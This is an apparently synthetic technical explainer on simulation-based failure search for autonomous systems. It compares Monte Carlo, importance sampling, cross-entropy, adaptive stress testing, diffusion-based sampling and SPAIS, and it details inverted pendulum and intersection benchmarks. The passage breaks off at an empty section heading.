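# Four Standard Test Problems for Failure Search in Autonomous Systems: Inverted Pendulum, Intersection, Lunar Lander and F-16

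## What failure search is and what a test problem must supply

Failure search means looking, in simulation, for circumstances in which an autonomous system breaks a safety requirement. The system may be an aircraft's autopilot, a car's driving software, or any other controller that acts on its own over time. Engineers search in simulators because real crashes are dangerous and expensive, and because a mature system fails so rarely that ordinary flying or driving turns up few examples. Researchers often try new search methods first on small control problems that a computer can run many times a second. Four of these are a pendulum held upright, a car crossing an intersection, a spacecraft landing on a pad, and an F-16 fighter pulling out of a dive.

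### One simulated run

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lays out the framework that later papers share. (A cyber-physical system is software coupled to a physical machine.) The system under test is the controller or policy whose failures the search looks for. It runs inside a simulator, which adds a disturbance at each time step. A disturbance is a random input, such as noise on a sensor reading or an unwanted torque. The simulator takes the whole sequence of disturbances in one run, x, and returns a trajectory f(x), the record of every state that the system and its surroundings passed through. If nothing else in the run is random, the same x always gives the same trajectory, so the search for failures is a search over x.

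The disturbance model, p(x), is the assumed probability distribution of disturbance sequences. Researchers build it from expert judgement or recorded data. The disturbance dimension is the number of random values in one run, which is the number of values per time step multiplied by the number of time steps. It can be far larger than the number of variables that describe the system. For example, the F-16 problem in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) has 13 state variables, but noise affects six readings at each of 200 time steps, so the disturbance dimension is 1,200.

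The robustness of a finished run is a number that measures how far the run stayed from failure. For two vehicles, it can be the smallest gap between them. Under the failure criterion, a run fails when its robustness is at or below a set threshold. Some papers equivalently flip the sign and count high values as bad. For more complicated requirements, researchers often write a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. One example in the survey forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A standard calculation then converts the formula into a robustness value, though Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large numerical values can dominate the result.

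The search treats the system as a black box. It supplies x and observes the output without needing to know how the controller works, so it can be used on neural networks and large commercial software. However, no number of safe runs proves that a system has no failures. Formal verification can sometimes prove this for small systems.

In a toy example with a single disturbance, x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robustness is 3 − |x| and the threshold is 0, so the run fails when x is at least 3 or at most −3. The failure probability P, the chance that a run fails when x comes from the disturbance model, is 0.0027, or about one run in 370. There are two failure modes, or distinct ways of failing, one on the right (x ≥ 3) and one on the left (x ≤ −3).

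### Four goals

Falsification is the search for any single run that breaks the requirement. In the toy example, x = 7 is enough, although a draw that extreme would occur about once in 400 billion tries.

A harder goal is to find the most likely failure, the failing run with the highest p(x). Here that is x = 3 or, equally, x = −3. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains why likelihood matters. In many domains, some sequence of events will almost always lead to a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Knowing that such a run exists is much less useful than knowing whether a failure requires a very unlikely coincidence or only a slightly bad sensor.

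Other researchers want samples from the whole failure distribution, which is the distribution of disturbances given that the run fails. Its density is p(x)/P on failing runs and zero on safe ones. Dividing by P makes the density integrate to one. In the toy example, half of the samples lie in each tail, and about 83 percent have a magnitude between 3 and 3.5.

Finally, there is the failure probability itself, 0.0027, which is what a regulator deciding on certification would ask for.

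*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for concentrating on the last of these, estimating the failure probability, because a method that does this well will also find failures, including the most likely one. That seems right for methods that map out the failure region as they go. The reverse does not hold, since the probability of 0.0027 can't be estimated from x = 7 or x = 3.

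With many disturbances, the most likely failure is also unlike a typical one. A draw of 1,200 independent standard normal numbers nearly always lies about 35 units from the origin (the square root of 1,200). The most likely failing sequence is the one closest to the origin, perhaps four units away. Its disturbances are much smaller overall than those in almost any failure that would happen by chance, so an engineer who studies only that run may get an unrepresentative picture of how the system fails.

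### What plain simulation costs

The simplest method is Monte Carlo simulation: draw N sequences from p(x), simulate them all, and take the share that fail as the estimate of P. Each run is like the toss of a coin that lands on "failure" with probability P. The share of failures therefore has mean P and standard deviation √(P(1 − P)/N). Dividing by P gives the coefficient of variation, the typical error as a fraction of the quantity itself, in the form that Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, use:

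coefficient of variation = √((1 − P) / (N·P))

Setting this to 0.1, a typical error of 10 percent, and solving for N gives N = 100(1 − P)/P. The simulation therefore has to run until it has produced about 100 failures.

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) ran two billion simulations of the lunar lander, equivalent to 520 days of computing on one fast processor core, and estimated its failure probability at 5.6 in ten million. The times in the last column below are based on that simulation speed.

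| Failure probability P | Runs needed for 10% error | Time on one core at the lander's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1 million | 6 hours |
| 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | about 180 million | 46 days |
| 1 × 10⁻⁹ | about 100 billion | 71 years |

The formula predicts the error well in practice. In one experiment by Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, a pendulum had a failure probability of 1.96 × 10⁻⁵, and each Monte Carlo trial used 50,000 runs, enough to see about one failure on average. The formula predicts a typical error of 101 percent for this case, and the errors over ten trials had a spread of 99 percent.

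### How the faster methods work

Importance sampling draws its runs from a proposal distribution q(x), under which failures are more common than under p(x). It corrects for this by weighting each failing run by p(x)/q(x) and averaging the weights over all N runs, with safe runs counting as zero. If the proposal in the toy example is a normal distribution centred on 3, half of the runs fail, and a failure at x = 3 has a weight of 0.011. The average is correct in expectation as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible. The best proposal is the failure distribution itself, because every run then fails with the same weight, P, and the estimate has no variance. However, writing down that distribution requires knowing P in advance.

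The toy proposal meets the formal condition, since a normal distribution is positive everywhere, but it produces a failure on the left only about once in a billion draws. A failure at x = −3 has a weight of about 730,000. Until a failure on the left appears, the estimate stays near 0.00135, half of the true value, and the samples show no sign of the error. Long runs make the problem worse because the weight of a run is a product over its time steps, so a mismatch of 5 percent per step grows to a factor of 17,000 over 200 steps. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) limits the weights with a "defensive" mixture, which takes a fixed share of the samples from p(x) itself. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, but the missed failures still turn up only as often as plain simulation would find them in that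 tenth of the runs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly and Sinha) reported evaluations 2 to 20 times faster than plain Monte Carlo on a simulated highway.

The cross-entropy method learns the proposal. It starts from a simple family of distributions, typically a Gaussian or a mixture of several. Each round draws a batch of runs, ranks them by robustness, keeps the worst fraction, and refits the distribution to those using importance weights. Kruse and colleagues keep the worst 2,000 of every 10,000. The robustness cutoff tightens each round until it reaches the real failure threshold. The method is quick, but the chosen family limits which distributions it can represent. A single Gaussian that covers both tails of the toy example wastes most of its draws between them. In 1,200 dimensions, a full Gaussian has about 720,000 covariance entries,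 far more than 10,000 runs can reliably estimate. Kruse and colleagues address this by using mixtures whose covariances vary freely only along a few directions.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each time step, the agent receives the state of the simulator and picks the next disturbance. In the version of Lee and colleagues, its reward at each step is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. A run that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus, and a run that ends safely incurs a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed failure. The penalty guides the agent toward failure before it has found one. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the most likely failing run has the highest total reward. Lee and colleagues used the method to find likely near-collisions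 in tests of prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The objective doesn't reward the agent for finding different kinds of failure, so an agent that has learned one good way to cause a failure tends to return variations on it. This is mode collapse, in which a search method returns only one or a few of the failure modes.

Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly proposes a new run based on the current one. It accepts the new run with a probability that depends on how the two compare under the target distribution, and otherwise stays at the current run. After enough steps, the visited runs follow the target distribution. When the target is the failure distribution, however, safe runs have zero density, so the algorithm rejects all of them and hardly moves if failures are rare. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer smooth the boundary between safe and failing runs so that near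 misses have nonzero density. Sequential methods instead move a population of runs through increasingly strict thresholds. Moving from a failure on the left to one on the right is still slow, because a wide region of safe runs lies between them. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, offers a faster variant, but according to Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, it needs derivatives from the simulator, which many simulators don't supply.

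Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn noise into realistic samples by reversing a gradual process of adding noise. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues train one to generate disturbance sequences for a requested level of robustness. Their method, DiFS, begins with samples from p(x). Each round sets a new threshold at a low quantile of the latest robustness values (the median in most of their problems) and trains the model on all runs so far that fall below it. The next round requests robustness levels between the threshold and outright failure, simulates the sequences the model generates, and adds the results to the training data. On a two-dimensional toy problem, requesting a robustness level cut the number of rounds from eight to four. Unlike a single Gaussian, a diffusion model can represent several failure modes at once, but it takes longer to train, and the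 sample probabilities needed for importance weights are harder to obtain. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that for deterministic systems its own form of diffusion-guided search reduces to optimal importance sampling over the inputs.

### How to score a method

For methods that estimate a probability, the natural score is the relative error, which is the estimate minus the true P, divided by the true P. A method that misses one of two equally likely failure modes estimates about half of the true probability, so its relative error is very close to −0.5. When Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer ran the cross-entropy method on their pendulum, it sampled falls in only one direction, and its average relative error was −0.54. The "true" P in such comparisons is itself an estimate. Theirs came from ten million Monte Carlo runs, which would produce about 200 failures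 at this failure probability. That leaves an uncertainty of roughly 7 percent, so differences of a few percentage points between methods mean little.

For methods that return failures, the easiest score is the sampler failure rate, the share of a trained method's samples that are failures. A high rate means the method wastes few runs. This rate is easily confused with the system's failure probability, but the two can differ enormously. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Plain simulation found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which suggests a failure probability below about 0.15 percent. Adaptive stress testing reached a sampler failure rate of 94.6 percent on the same software. DiFS reached only 3.1 percent, but its failures were more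 varied and far more likely under the disturbance model than those from adaptive stress testing.

Density and coverage are meant to measure what the sampler failure rate leaves out. Both compare a method's failures with a Monte Carlo reference, a set of failures found by plain random simulation that researchers treat as the truth. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) defined both metrics for image generators. Each reference failure is surrounded by a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference failures. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one of the method's failures, which shows how much of the variety the method reaches. Density is the average number of balls that each of the method's failures falls into, divided by k, and it shows how typical those failures are.

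In the earlier toy example, the ten reference failures are at ±3.1, ±3.2, ±3.3, ±3.4 and ±3.5. With k = 1, every ball has a radius of 0.1. Method A has collapsed and returns x = 3.32 ten times. Method B returns four safe runs and six failures, at ±3.14, ±3.26 and ±3.43.

| | Sampler failure rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

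Method A wastes no runs and its failures are all typical, but they fall in only two of the ten balls, and none are on the left side. Coverage is the only metric that ranks the two methods correctly.

If a method sampled the failure distribution exactly, its density would average 1, though single results can be higher. Its coverage would average about 0.97 with k = 5, the setting that Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues use. They compare 1,000 samples with 1,000 reference failures. These sets are fairly small, since *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports that density is unreliable at 10,000 samples or fewer. Unusual reference points can also inflate density, a problem that *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) tries to fix.

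Coverage can also mislead, depending on the space in which one measures distance. In an F-16 experiment by Kruse and colleagues, the method with the highest coverage, 0.89, found only aerodynamic stalls and no crashes into the ground. Its probability estimate was about 99.8 percent too low. Kruse and colleagues computed coverage over the disturbances, where a stall and a crash can apparently look much alike, rather than over the trajectories, where they clearly differ.

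Both scores also need reference failures to compare against. None were available for the truck software, because plain simulation never produced a collision. Small test problems are valuable in large part because they take little enough compute that brute-force simulation can still find these reference failures.

### What a test problem has to state

A test problem must specify five things so that others can repeat an experiment or compare two methods on it. The first is the dynamics, the equations that carry the state from one time step to the next, together with the starting state. The second is the controller, which is the system under test, and its settings, since a badly tuned controller fails often and makes any search look good. The third is the disturbance model, which specifies which quantities receive noise, how large the noise is, and whether successive values are independent.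 Small changes in the noise can have a large effect, as in the toy example, where raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 raises the failure probability from 0.0027 to 0.0124. The fourth is the horizon, the number of time steps, which determines the disturbance dimension and how much time the system has in which to fail. The fifth is the failure criterion, including its threshold.

Problems that share a name often differ on several of these points. The two 2024 papers led by Delecki both include an inverted pendulum with torque disturbances. In the diffusion paper, a run lasts 100 steps and fails when the pendulum leans more than 30 degrees. In the importance sampling paper, a run lasts 20 steps and the limit is 45 degrees. The controllers also differ. The failure probabilities are 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.96 × 10⁻⁵, respectively, more than a factor of ten apart, so a method's score on one pendulum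 is weak evidence of how it would do on the other.

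## The inverted pendulum

An inverted pendulum is a rod that stands on its pivot, like a broomstick on a fingertip, and falls over unless something keeps correcting it. Green's *Equations of Motion for the Cart and Pole Control Task* quotes Lundberg and Barton, who call the pendulum a favourite lecture demonstration in physics and control courses and a common model for controlling rockets and missiles.

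Reinforcement learning researchers adopted two versions of the inverted pendulum. In one, a cart slides back and forth under a hinged pole. In the other, the pivot stays in place and a motor turns the rod directly. The failure search studies below use the motor version. Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, includes the cart version under the name "Inverted Pendulum" and the motor version under the name "Pendulum". Its *Inverted Pendulum* page traces the cart version to Barto, Sutton and Anderson. RL-CSuite's *Pendulum* takes most of its settings for the motor version from a 1997 paper by Atkeson and Santamaria.

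### The equation of motion and the angle of no return

Let θ be the angle from upright, ω the angular velocity and u the motor's torque. For a uniform rod of mass m and length l, gravity acts at the midpoint and exerts a torque of (mgl/2) sin θ. The rod's moment of inertia about its end, which measures its resistance to being turned, is ml²/3. Dividing the total torque by the moment of inertia gives the angular acceleration:

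dω/dt = (3g/2l) sin θ + (3/ml²) u

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) gives the Gymnasium version in this form, with m = 1 kg, l = 1 m, g = 10 m/s² and time steps of 0.05 seconds. The documentation for Gymnasium's *Pendulum* gives the same default g and lists limits of −2 to 2 N·m for torque, −8 to 8 rad/s for angular velocity, and 200 steps per run. Each Gymnasium run starts at a random angle, and the task is to swing the rod up. A test that counts a 30-degree lean as a failure has to start with the rod near upright instead.

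With these numbers the equation becomes dω/dt = 15 sin θ + 3u. The motor's full torque against the fall contributes −6. The two terms balance when 15 sin θ = 6, so sin θ = 0.4 and θ is 0.41 radians, or about 24 degrees. If the pendulum starts at rest, the motor can lift the rod back up from a smaller angle, but from a larger one the rod falls whatever the controller does.

Whether the motor can keep the pendulum from falling depends on the pendulum's speed as well as its angle. An energy calculation shows that a pendulum passing through upright at more than 1.56 rad/s will go past the point of no return even if the motor opposes it with full torque from then on.

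Without the torque limit, the problem would be close to trivial. A controller could apply u = −5 sin θ to cancel gravity, add some damping, and withstand all but violent disturbances. The limit creates a region from which no controller can recover, and the goal of the search is to find sequences of disturbances that carry the pendulum into it. Resisting a steady outside push of 1 N·m leaves the controller only 1 N·m to counter gravity, which lowers the no-return angle from 24 degrees to 11.5. Many moderate pushes in the same direction are therefore an efficient way to make the pendulum fall. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues found in their diffusion study that the two failure modes correspond to a roughly constant torque in one direction or the other.

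### One name, several tests

The Stanford research group that used the two 2024 pendulums compared earlier had already used a third version. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) sampled that pendulum's failures using derivatives of the simulator.

| | Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer | Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues | Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer |
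|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Neural network (two layers of 32 units) | Proportional-derivative | Nonlinear rule |
| Random torque | Gaussian, size 0.1 | Gaussian, variance 0.5 | Size not stated |
| Time steps | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Failure limit | 0.5 rad (29°) | 30° | π/4 rad (45°) |
| Failure probability | about 3 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ |

A proportional-derivative controller sets the torque from the current angle and its rate of change. The neural network learned its policy by reinforcement learning over a million time steps.

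The probabilities span a factor of about 150. The 2023 figure is a rough estimate from 30 failures in 10,000 runs, but it is about 14 times the diffusion study's figure, even though the 2023 noise is smaller and the failure limits are nearly the same. The neural network may be a worse controller. Each random torque in the 2023 study also lasts 0.1 seconds, twice Gymnasium's time step, so it has longer to destabilize the pendulum. The size of the noise is unclear too, because the 2023 paper gives 0.1 N·m as the variance, but N·m is the unit of a standard deviation. If 0.1 is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.32 N·m.

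Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer chose 0.5 radians as the angle at which gravity overcomes the motor. With Gymnasium's constants that angle is 0.41 radians, so either they used different constants or they rounded up. All three limits are beyond 0.41 radians, and a pendulum that started near upright is still moving outward when it crosses any of them. With Gymnasium's constants, it could then recover only if a disturbance happened to push it back toward upright.

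Other versions change the physics or the source of the noise. JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum* puts a ball at the end of a massless beam and adds friction. With the same mass, length, gravity and torque limit as in Gymnasium, the no-return angle for a ball on a beam is 11.5 degrees, less than half that of the rod. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), the controller computes the angular velocity that would bring the rod upright and applies a torque to reach it. This keeps the pendulum up when the controller is given the true state, so failures come from perception errors. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) uses a camera-based pendulum to determine how large those errors can be before the failure probability exceeds 0.1.

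Recent papers also use the pendulum to develop and analyse controllers:

- *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the controller a mass and length of 1.2 when the true values are 1, to see whether it stays safe with a wrong model.
- *Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States* (2025) uses a two-metre pendulum and hides the strength of gravity and friction from the controller.
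- *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) starts the rod near the bottom and allows only torques of −2, 0 and 2. The motor is too weak to lift the rod directly, so the controller has to swing it.
- *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample Efficient Experimentation* (2026) also requires a swing-up, but in 20 steps of 0.2 seconds, with a small random kick to the angular velocity after each one.

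### How SPAIS works

In December 2024, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer introduced state-dependent proposal adaptive importance sampling, or SPAIS. SPAIS learns a distribution q(x | s) for the disturbance at a single time step, given the current state s, because fitting a proposal distribution to a whole run is hard when the run contains hundreds of random values. For the pendulum, small neural networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units take the angle and angular velocity as inputs and output the mean and variance of a Gaussian, from which the simulator draws the next torque.

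This design lets a single Gaussian per step produce two failure modes. Suppose the networks have learned to push left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right. The first few random torques tip the pendulum slightly to one side, and the proposal then pushes it further that way, so the pendulum falls left in some runs and right in others. The trained proposal in the study behaves like this. If a Gaussian ignores the state and its mean favours one side, it rarely produces falls on the other.

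A proposal that chooses disturbances one step at a time can, in principle, be perfect. Let d(x | s) be the disturbance model for one step, and V(s) the chance of failing from state s in the time that remains. The perfect proposal draws x with density d(x | s) · V(s′)/V(s), where s′ is the state that x leads to, so it favours each disturbance in proportion to the chance of failure that follows. Nobody knows V in advance, and it depends on the time left, which is not one of the pendulum's two state variables. The learned Gaussian is therefore only an approximation.

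The importance weight also becomes simple. The probability of a run is a product of the probability of its starting state and, at each step, the probabilities of the disturbance, the sensor reading, the controller's action and the next state. Sampling from q instead of d changes only the disturbance terms. Everything else cancels when one divides the run's probability under the disturbance model by its probability under the proposal:

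w = ∏ₜ d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

The calculation needs no formula for the physics, the sensors or the controller, so SPAIS can treat the system as a black box, although it must read the simulator's state at every step. Suppose d is a standard normal distribution and q is the same distribution shifted by one standard deviation. At the centre of q, a draw has a ratio d/q of e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. A run of 20 such draws has a weight of e^(−10), or about 0.00005.

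SPAIS trains the networks by minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence from the failure distribution to the proposal. This is the average, over true failures, of the logarithm of the ratio of the failure distribution's density to the proposal's. It becomes very large when the proposal gives almost no probability to some kind of failure that occurs, so minimising it favours covering every mode over fitting one mode closely. But computing the average requires a supply of failures, which the method is trying to find.

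SPAIS builds up that supply as it trains. The proposal starts as a copy of the disturbance model, and the algorithm keeps a set of runs drawn from it. In each round, it simulates an equal number of new runs and compares each with one in the set. The new run replaces the old one with probability min(1, w̃(new)/w̃(old)), where w̃ is the importance weight multiplied by a smoothed version of the failure test. With the setting used in the study, a run that misses the failure threshold by 0.01 gets a factor of 0.27 from the smoothed test, and one that misses by 0.05 gets 0.007. Near misses can therefore enter the set and guide the search toward real failures. At the end of each round, the algorithm adjusts the networks to make the disturbances in the set more probable.

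The algorithm also stores every simulated run and its weight in a buffer, including the runs it rejects. The final estimate of the failure probability averages over this buffer and uses the exact failure test, so the smoothing affects the training but not the definition of failure.

### Four systems and their errors

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer tested SPAIS on four systems.

| System | Failure probability | State variables | Disturbances per step | Steps | Disturbance dimension |
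|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 6 | 200 | 1,200 |

In the crosswalk problem, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian. The disturbances change the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's perception of the pedestrian's position and speed. In the aircraft problem, a second aircraft varies its vertical speed while a collision avoidance system tells the pilot to climb or descend. The F-16 problem adds noise to the autopilot's readings of the aircraft's orientation and rotation.

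Each method was given ten trials per system, with 50,000 simulated runs per trial. The study compared SPAIS with plain Monte Carlo, a cross-entropy method whose proposal ignores the state, and PG-AIS, which trains a reinforcement learning policy to choose the disturbances. PG-AIS comes from *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022), whose tests included a pendulum with a small set of possible torques instead of a continuous range.

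In the table below, "relative" is the average relative error, and "absolute" is the average size of that error regardless of sign. The figure after ± is the spread over the ten trials.

| Method | Error | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Relative | −0.39 ± 0.99 | 0.15 ± 0.36 | 0.30 ± 0.55 | 0.39 ± 0.88 |
| | Absolute | 0.81 ± 0.65 | 0.28 ± 0.27 | 0.54 ± 0.26 | 0.74 ± 0.70 |
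| Cross-entropy | Relative | −0.54 ± 0.05 | −0.22 ± 0.11 | −0.18 ± 0.50 | 0.63 ± 1.75 |
| | Absolute | 0.53 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.11 | 0.26 ± 0.43 | 1.13 ± 1.09 |
| PG-AIS | Relative | −0.41 ± 0.28 | −0.26 ± 0.55 | −0.91 ± 0.10 | −0.91 ± 0.45 |
| | Absolute | 0.47 ± 0.16 | 0.41 ± 0.44 | 0.91 ± 0.10 | 0.94 ± 0.58 |
| SPAIS | Relative | −0.04 ± 0.06 | −0.02 ± 0.13 | −0.05 ± 0.27 | 0.06 ± 0.10 |
| | Absolute | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.18 ± 0.21 | 0.09 ± 0.07 |

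Monte Carlo's average error of −0.39 on the pendulum is due to chance rather than bias. Each trial is expected to produce only about one failure, so about 38 percent of trials should produce none and return an estimate of zero. One failure gives an estimate that is almost exactly right, and two give double the true value. An average error of −0.39 means that the ten trials produced about six failures in total, when 9.8 were expected. A shortfall at least that large happens about one time in seven.

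The cross-entropy method's −0.54 is a different kind of error, because missing one of two equally likely directions of fall accounts for −0.5 of it. The remaining 0.04 is within the uncertainty of the reference probability. The small spread of 0.05 makes this error dangerous, because an engineer who repeated the analysis ten times without knowing the true probability would get ten similar answers and might trust them, though all would be about half the true value.

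SPAIS has the smallest average error on every system. Its relative errors are about as large as the uncertainty in the reference probabilities (roughly 4 to 7 percent), so they are not evidence that SPAIS is biased. To match its 6 percent spread on the pendulum, plain simulation would need about 14 million runs, roughly 280 times as many as SPAIS used. This comparison excludes the time needed to train the networks.

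SPAIS's advantage is smallest on the aircraft problem, where its absolute error is 0.18 and the cross-entropy method's is 0.26. The cross-entropy proposal mostly sends the other aircraft below, while SPAIS samples approaches from above and below equally. At the crosswalk, both methods steer the pedestrian into the car's path, but SPAIS also slows the pedestrian down, which keeps them there longer. On the F-16, SPAIS increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the autopilot starts to pull up, which delays the manoeuvre. That timing depends on the aircraft's state, so a proposal that doesn't use the state can't reproduce it.

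These small errors are averages over experiments in which the failure probability was already known. Dietrich and colleagues point out that it is hard to judge how much confidence an importance sampling estimate deserves when simulations are limited. They derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a chosen level of confidence, provided the weights have a maximum. For 50,000 runs, a maximum weight of 10 and 95 percent confidence, one term of that bound is already 0.0017, almost 90 times the pendulum's failure probability. The bound would need far more runs to be useful for a failure this rare.

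### What the pendulum can and cannot test

The pendulum is a good test for mode collapse. It has two easily recognised failure modes, falling left and falling right, which are equally probable with a symmetric controller. Counting the falls in each direction shows whether a method has missed one. Simulation also takes little compute. The diffusion study's 20 million reference runs took 3.5 days on one processor core, or about 15 milliseconds each.

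The inverted pendulum is a much weaker test of whether a method can find a small or unexpected failure mode. If a mode accounted for 2 percent of the failure probability, missing it would change the estimate by only 2 percent, well below the 7 percent uncertainty in the reference. A learned controller makes the problem somewhat more realistic in this respect. With the neural network controller in the 2023 study, the pendulum was harder to topple in one direction than in the other, and in some of the falls in the harder direction it paused before going over.

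The pendulum is also unusually easy to search. Only one random value enters at each step, pushing steadily either way brings the system closer to failure, and the lean angle measures how close it is. With a car's planner, a small change in what it perceives may switch it from braking to driving on, with no near miss to guide the search. Warner and colleagues add that commercial driving planners are far more robust than the academic ones researchers had previously tried these samplers on, so their failures are rarer and harder to sample.

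## The four-way intersection

The disturbances in the intersection problem affect only what one car perceives of another, unlike those in the pendulum problem, which push on the machine itself. A self-driving car approaches a crossroads and sets its speed using slightly wrong readings of another car's position and velocity. The search is for sequences of wrong readings that end in a collision or a near miss.

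The simulator is HighwayEnv, a free library of small driving tasks that the Farama Foundation maintains alongside Gymnasium. Researchers call the car under test the ego vehicle, or ego, and the other car the intruder.

### The junction and the ego's speed rule

The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* defines the layout. Two roads cross at right angles, with one lane in each direction, approaches 100 metres long and a speed limit of 10 m/s (36 km/h). The east–west road has the right of way. By default the ego vehicle starts in the south, so it has to yield. The standard task fills the junction with traffic, but the failure search studies keep only one other car.

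At each time step, the ego receives the intruder's position and velocity along two axes. The simulator adds a random error to each of these four values. The ego follows a fixed path, so it chooses only its speed.

In the 2024 diffusion study, Delecki and colleagues test a rule that sets the ego's speed from the time to collision, which is the distance to the other car divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In an example from the Farama Foundation's *Observations* page, a car 25 m ahead is moving at 15 m/s. An ego driving at 25 m/s would reach it in 2.5 seconds and one at 20 m/s in 5 seconds, while one at 15 m/s would never reach it.

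Time to collision is very sensitive to velocity errors when the gap is closing slowly. A 10 m gap closing at 2 m/s leaves 5 seconds, but a sensor error of 1 m/s changes the calculated time to either 3.3 or 10 seconds. If the ego vehicle brakes only when this time is below a cutoff, one modest error can switch it from braking to driving on. Delecki and colleagues don't give the cutoffs they used.

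### The Intelligent Driver Model

The intruder in the 2024 study follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how a driver speeds up and slows down behind another car. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published it in 2000 to simulate traffic jams. The Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page states it as:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d\*/d)²]

d\* = d₀ + Tv + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, d is the distance to the car in front, and Δv is the speed at which the gap is closing. The other symbols are fixed settings, and the intersection task changes three of them.

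| Symbol | Meaning | HighwayEnv default | Intersection task |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Target speed | At most the speed limit | At most 10 m/s |
| a | Desired maximum acceleration | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| b | Desired maximum braking | 5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| d₀ | Distance wanted when stationary | 10 m | 7 m |
| T | Time gap wanted to the car in front | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| δ | How sharply acceleration fades near the target speed | 4 | 4 |

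The term (v/v₀)^δ reduces the car's acceleration as it nears its target speed. At the target speed, the term equals 1 and cancels the leading 1, so the car stops accelerating. The term (d\*/d)² makes the car brake for the one in front. The desired distance d\* grows with the car's own speed, through Tv, and with the closing speed, through the last term. Because the ratio is squared, the car brakes much harder once the actual distance falls below the desired one.

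Suppose a car is driving at 8 m/s with a target of 10 m/s. On an empty road, the intersection settings give an acceleration of 3.5 m/s². If another car is 20 m ahead, also at 8 m/s, then d\* is 19 m and the formula gives gentle braking of 1.9 m/s². If the car ahead has stopped, d\* rises to 26.5 m and the formula gives braking of 7 m/s², which HighwayEnv caps at 6 m/s².

An error in the measured distance directly affects the car's acceleration. If the sensor places the moving car at 25 m instead of 20, the formula gives an acceleration of 0.08 m/s², so the car holds its speed when it should be slowing down. A single bad reading does little harm, because the next one will probably correct it. An accident usually requires several errors in the same direction, or one when the car has no time to recover.

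*The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* explains that d in the original model is the bumper-to-bumper gap. HighwayEnv appears to measure d between the centres of the cars, since the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* adds a car's length to the default value of d₀. If so, the intersection task's d₀ of 7 m leaves 2 m between stationary cars. The code can also make drivers differ by drawing δ at random between 3.5 and 4.5.

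### The 2024 version and what 0.06 units means

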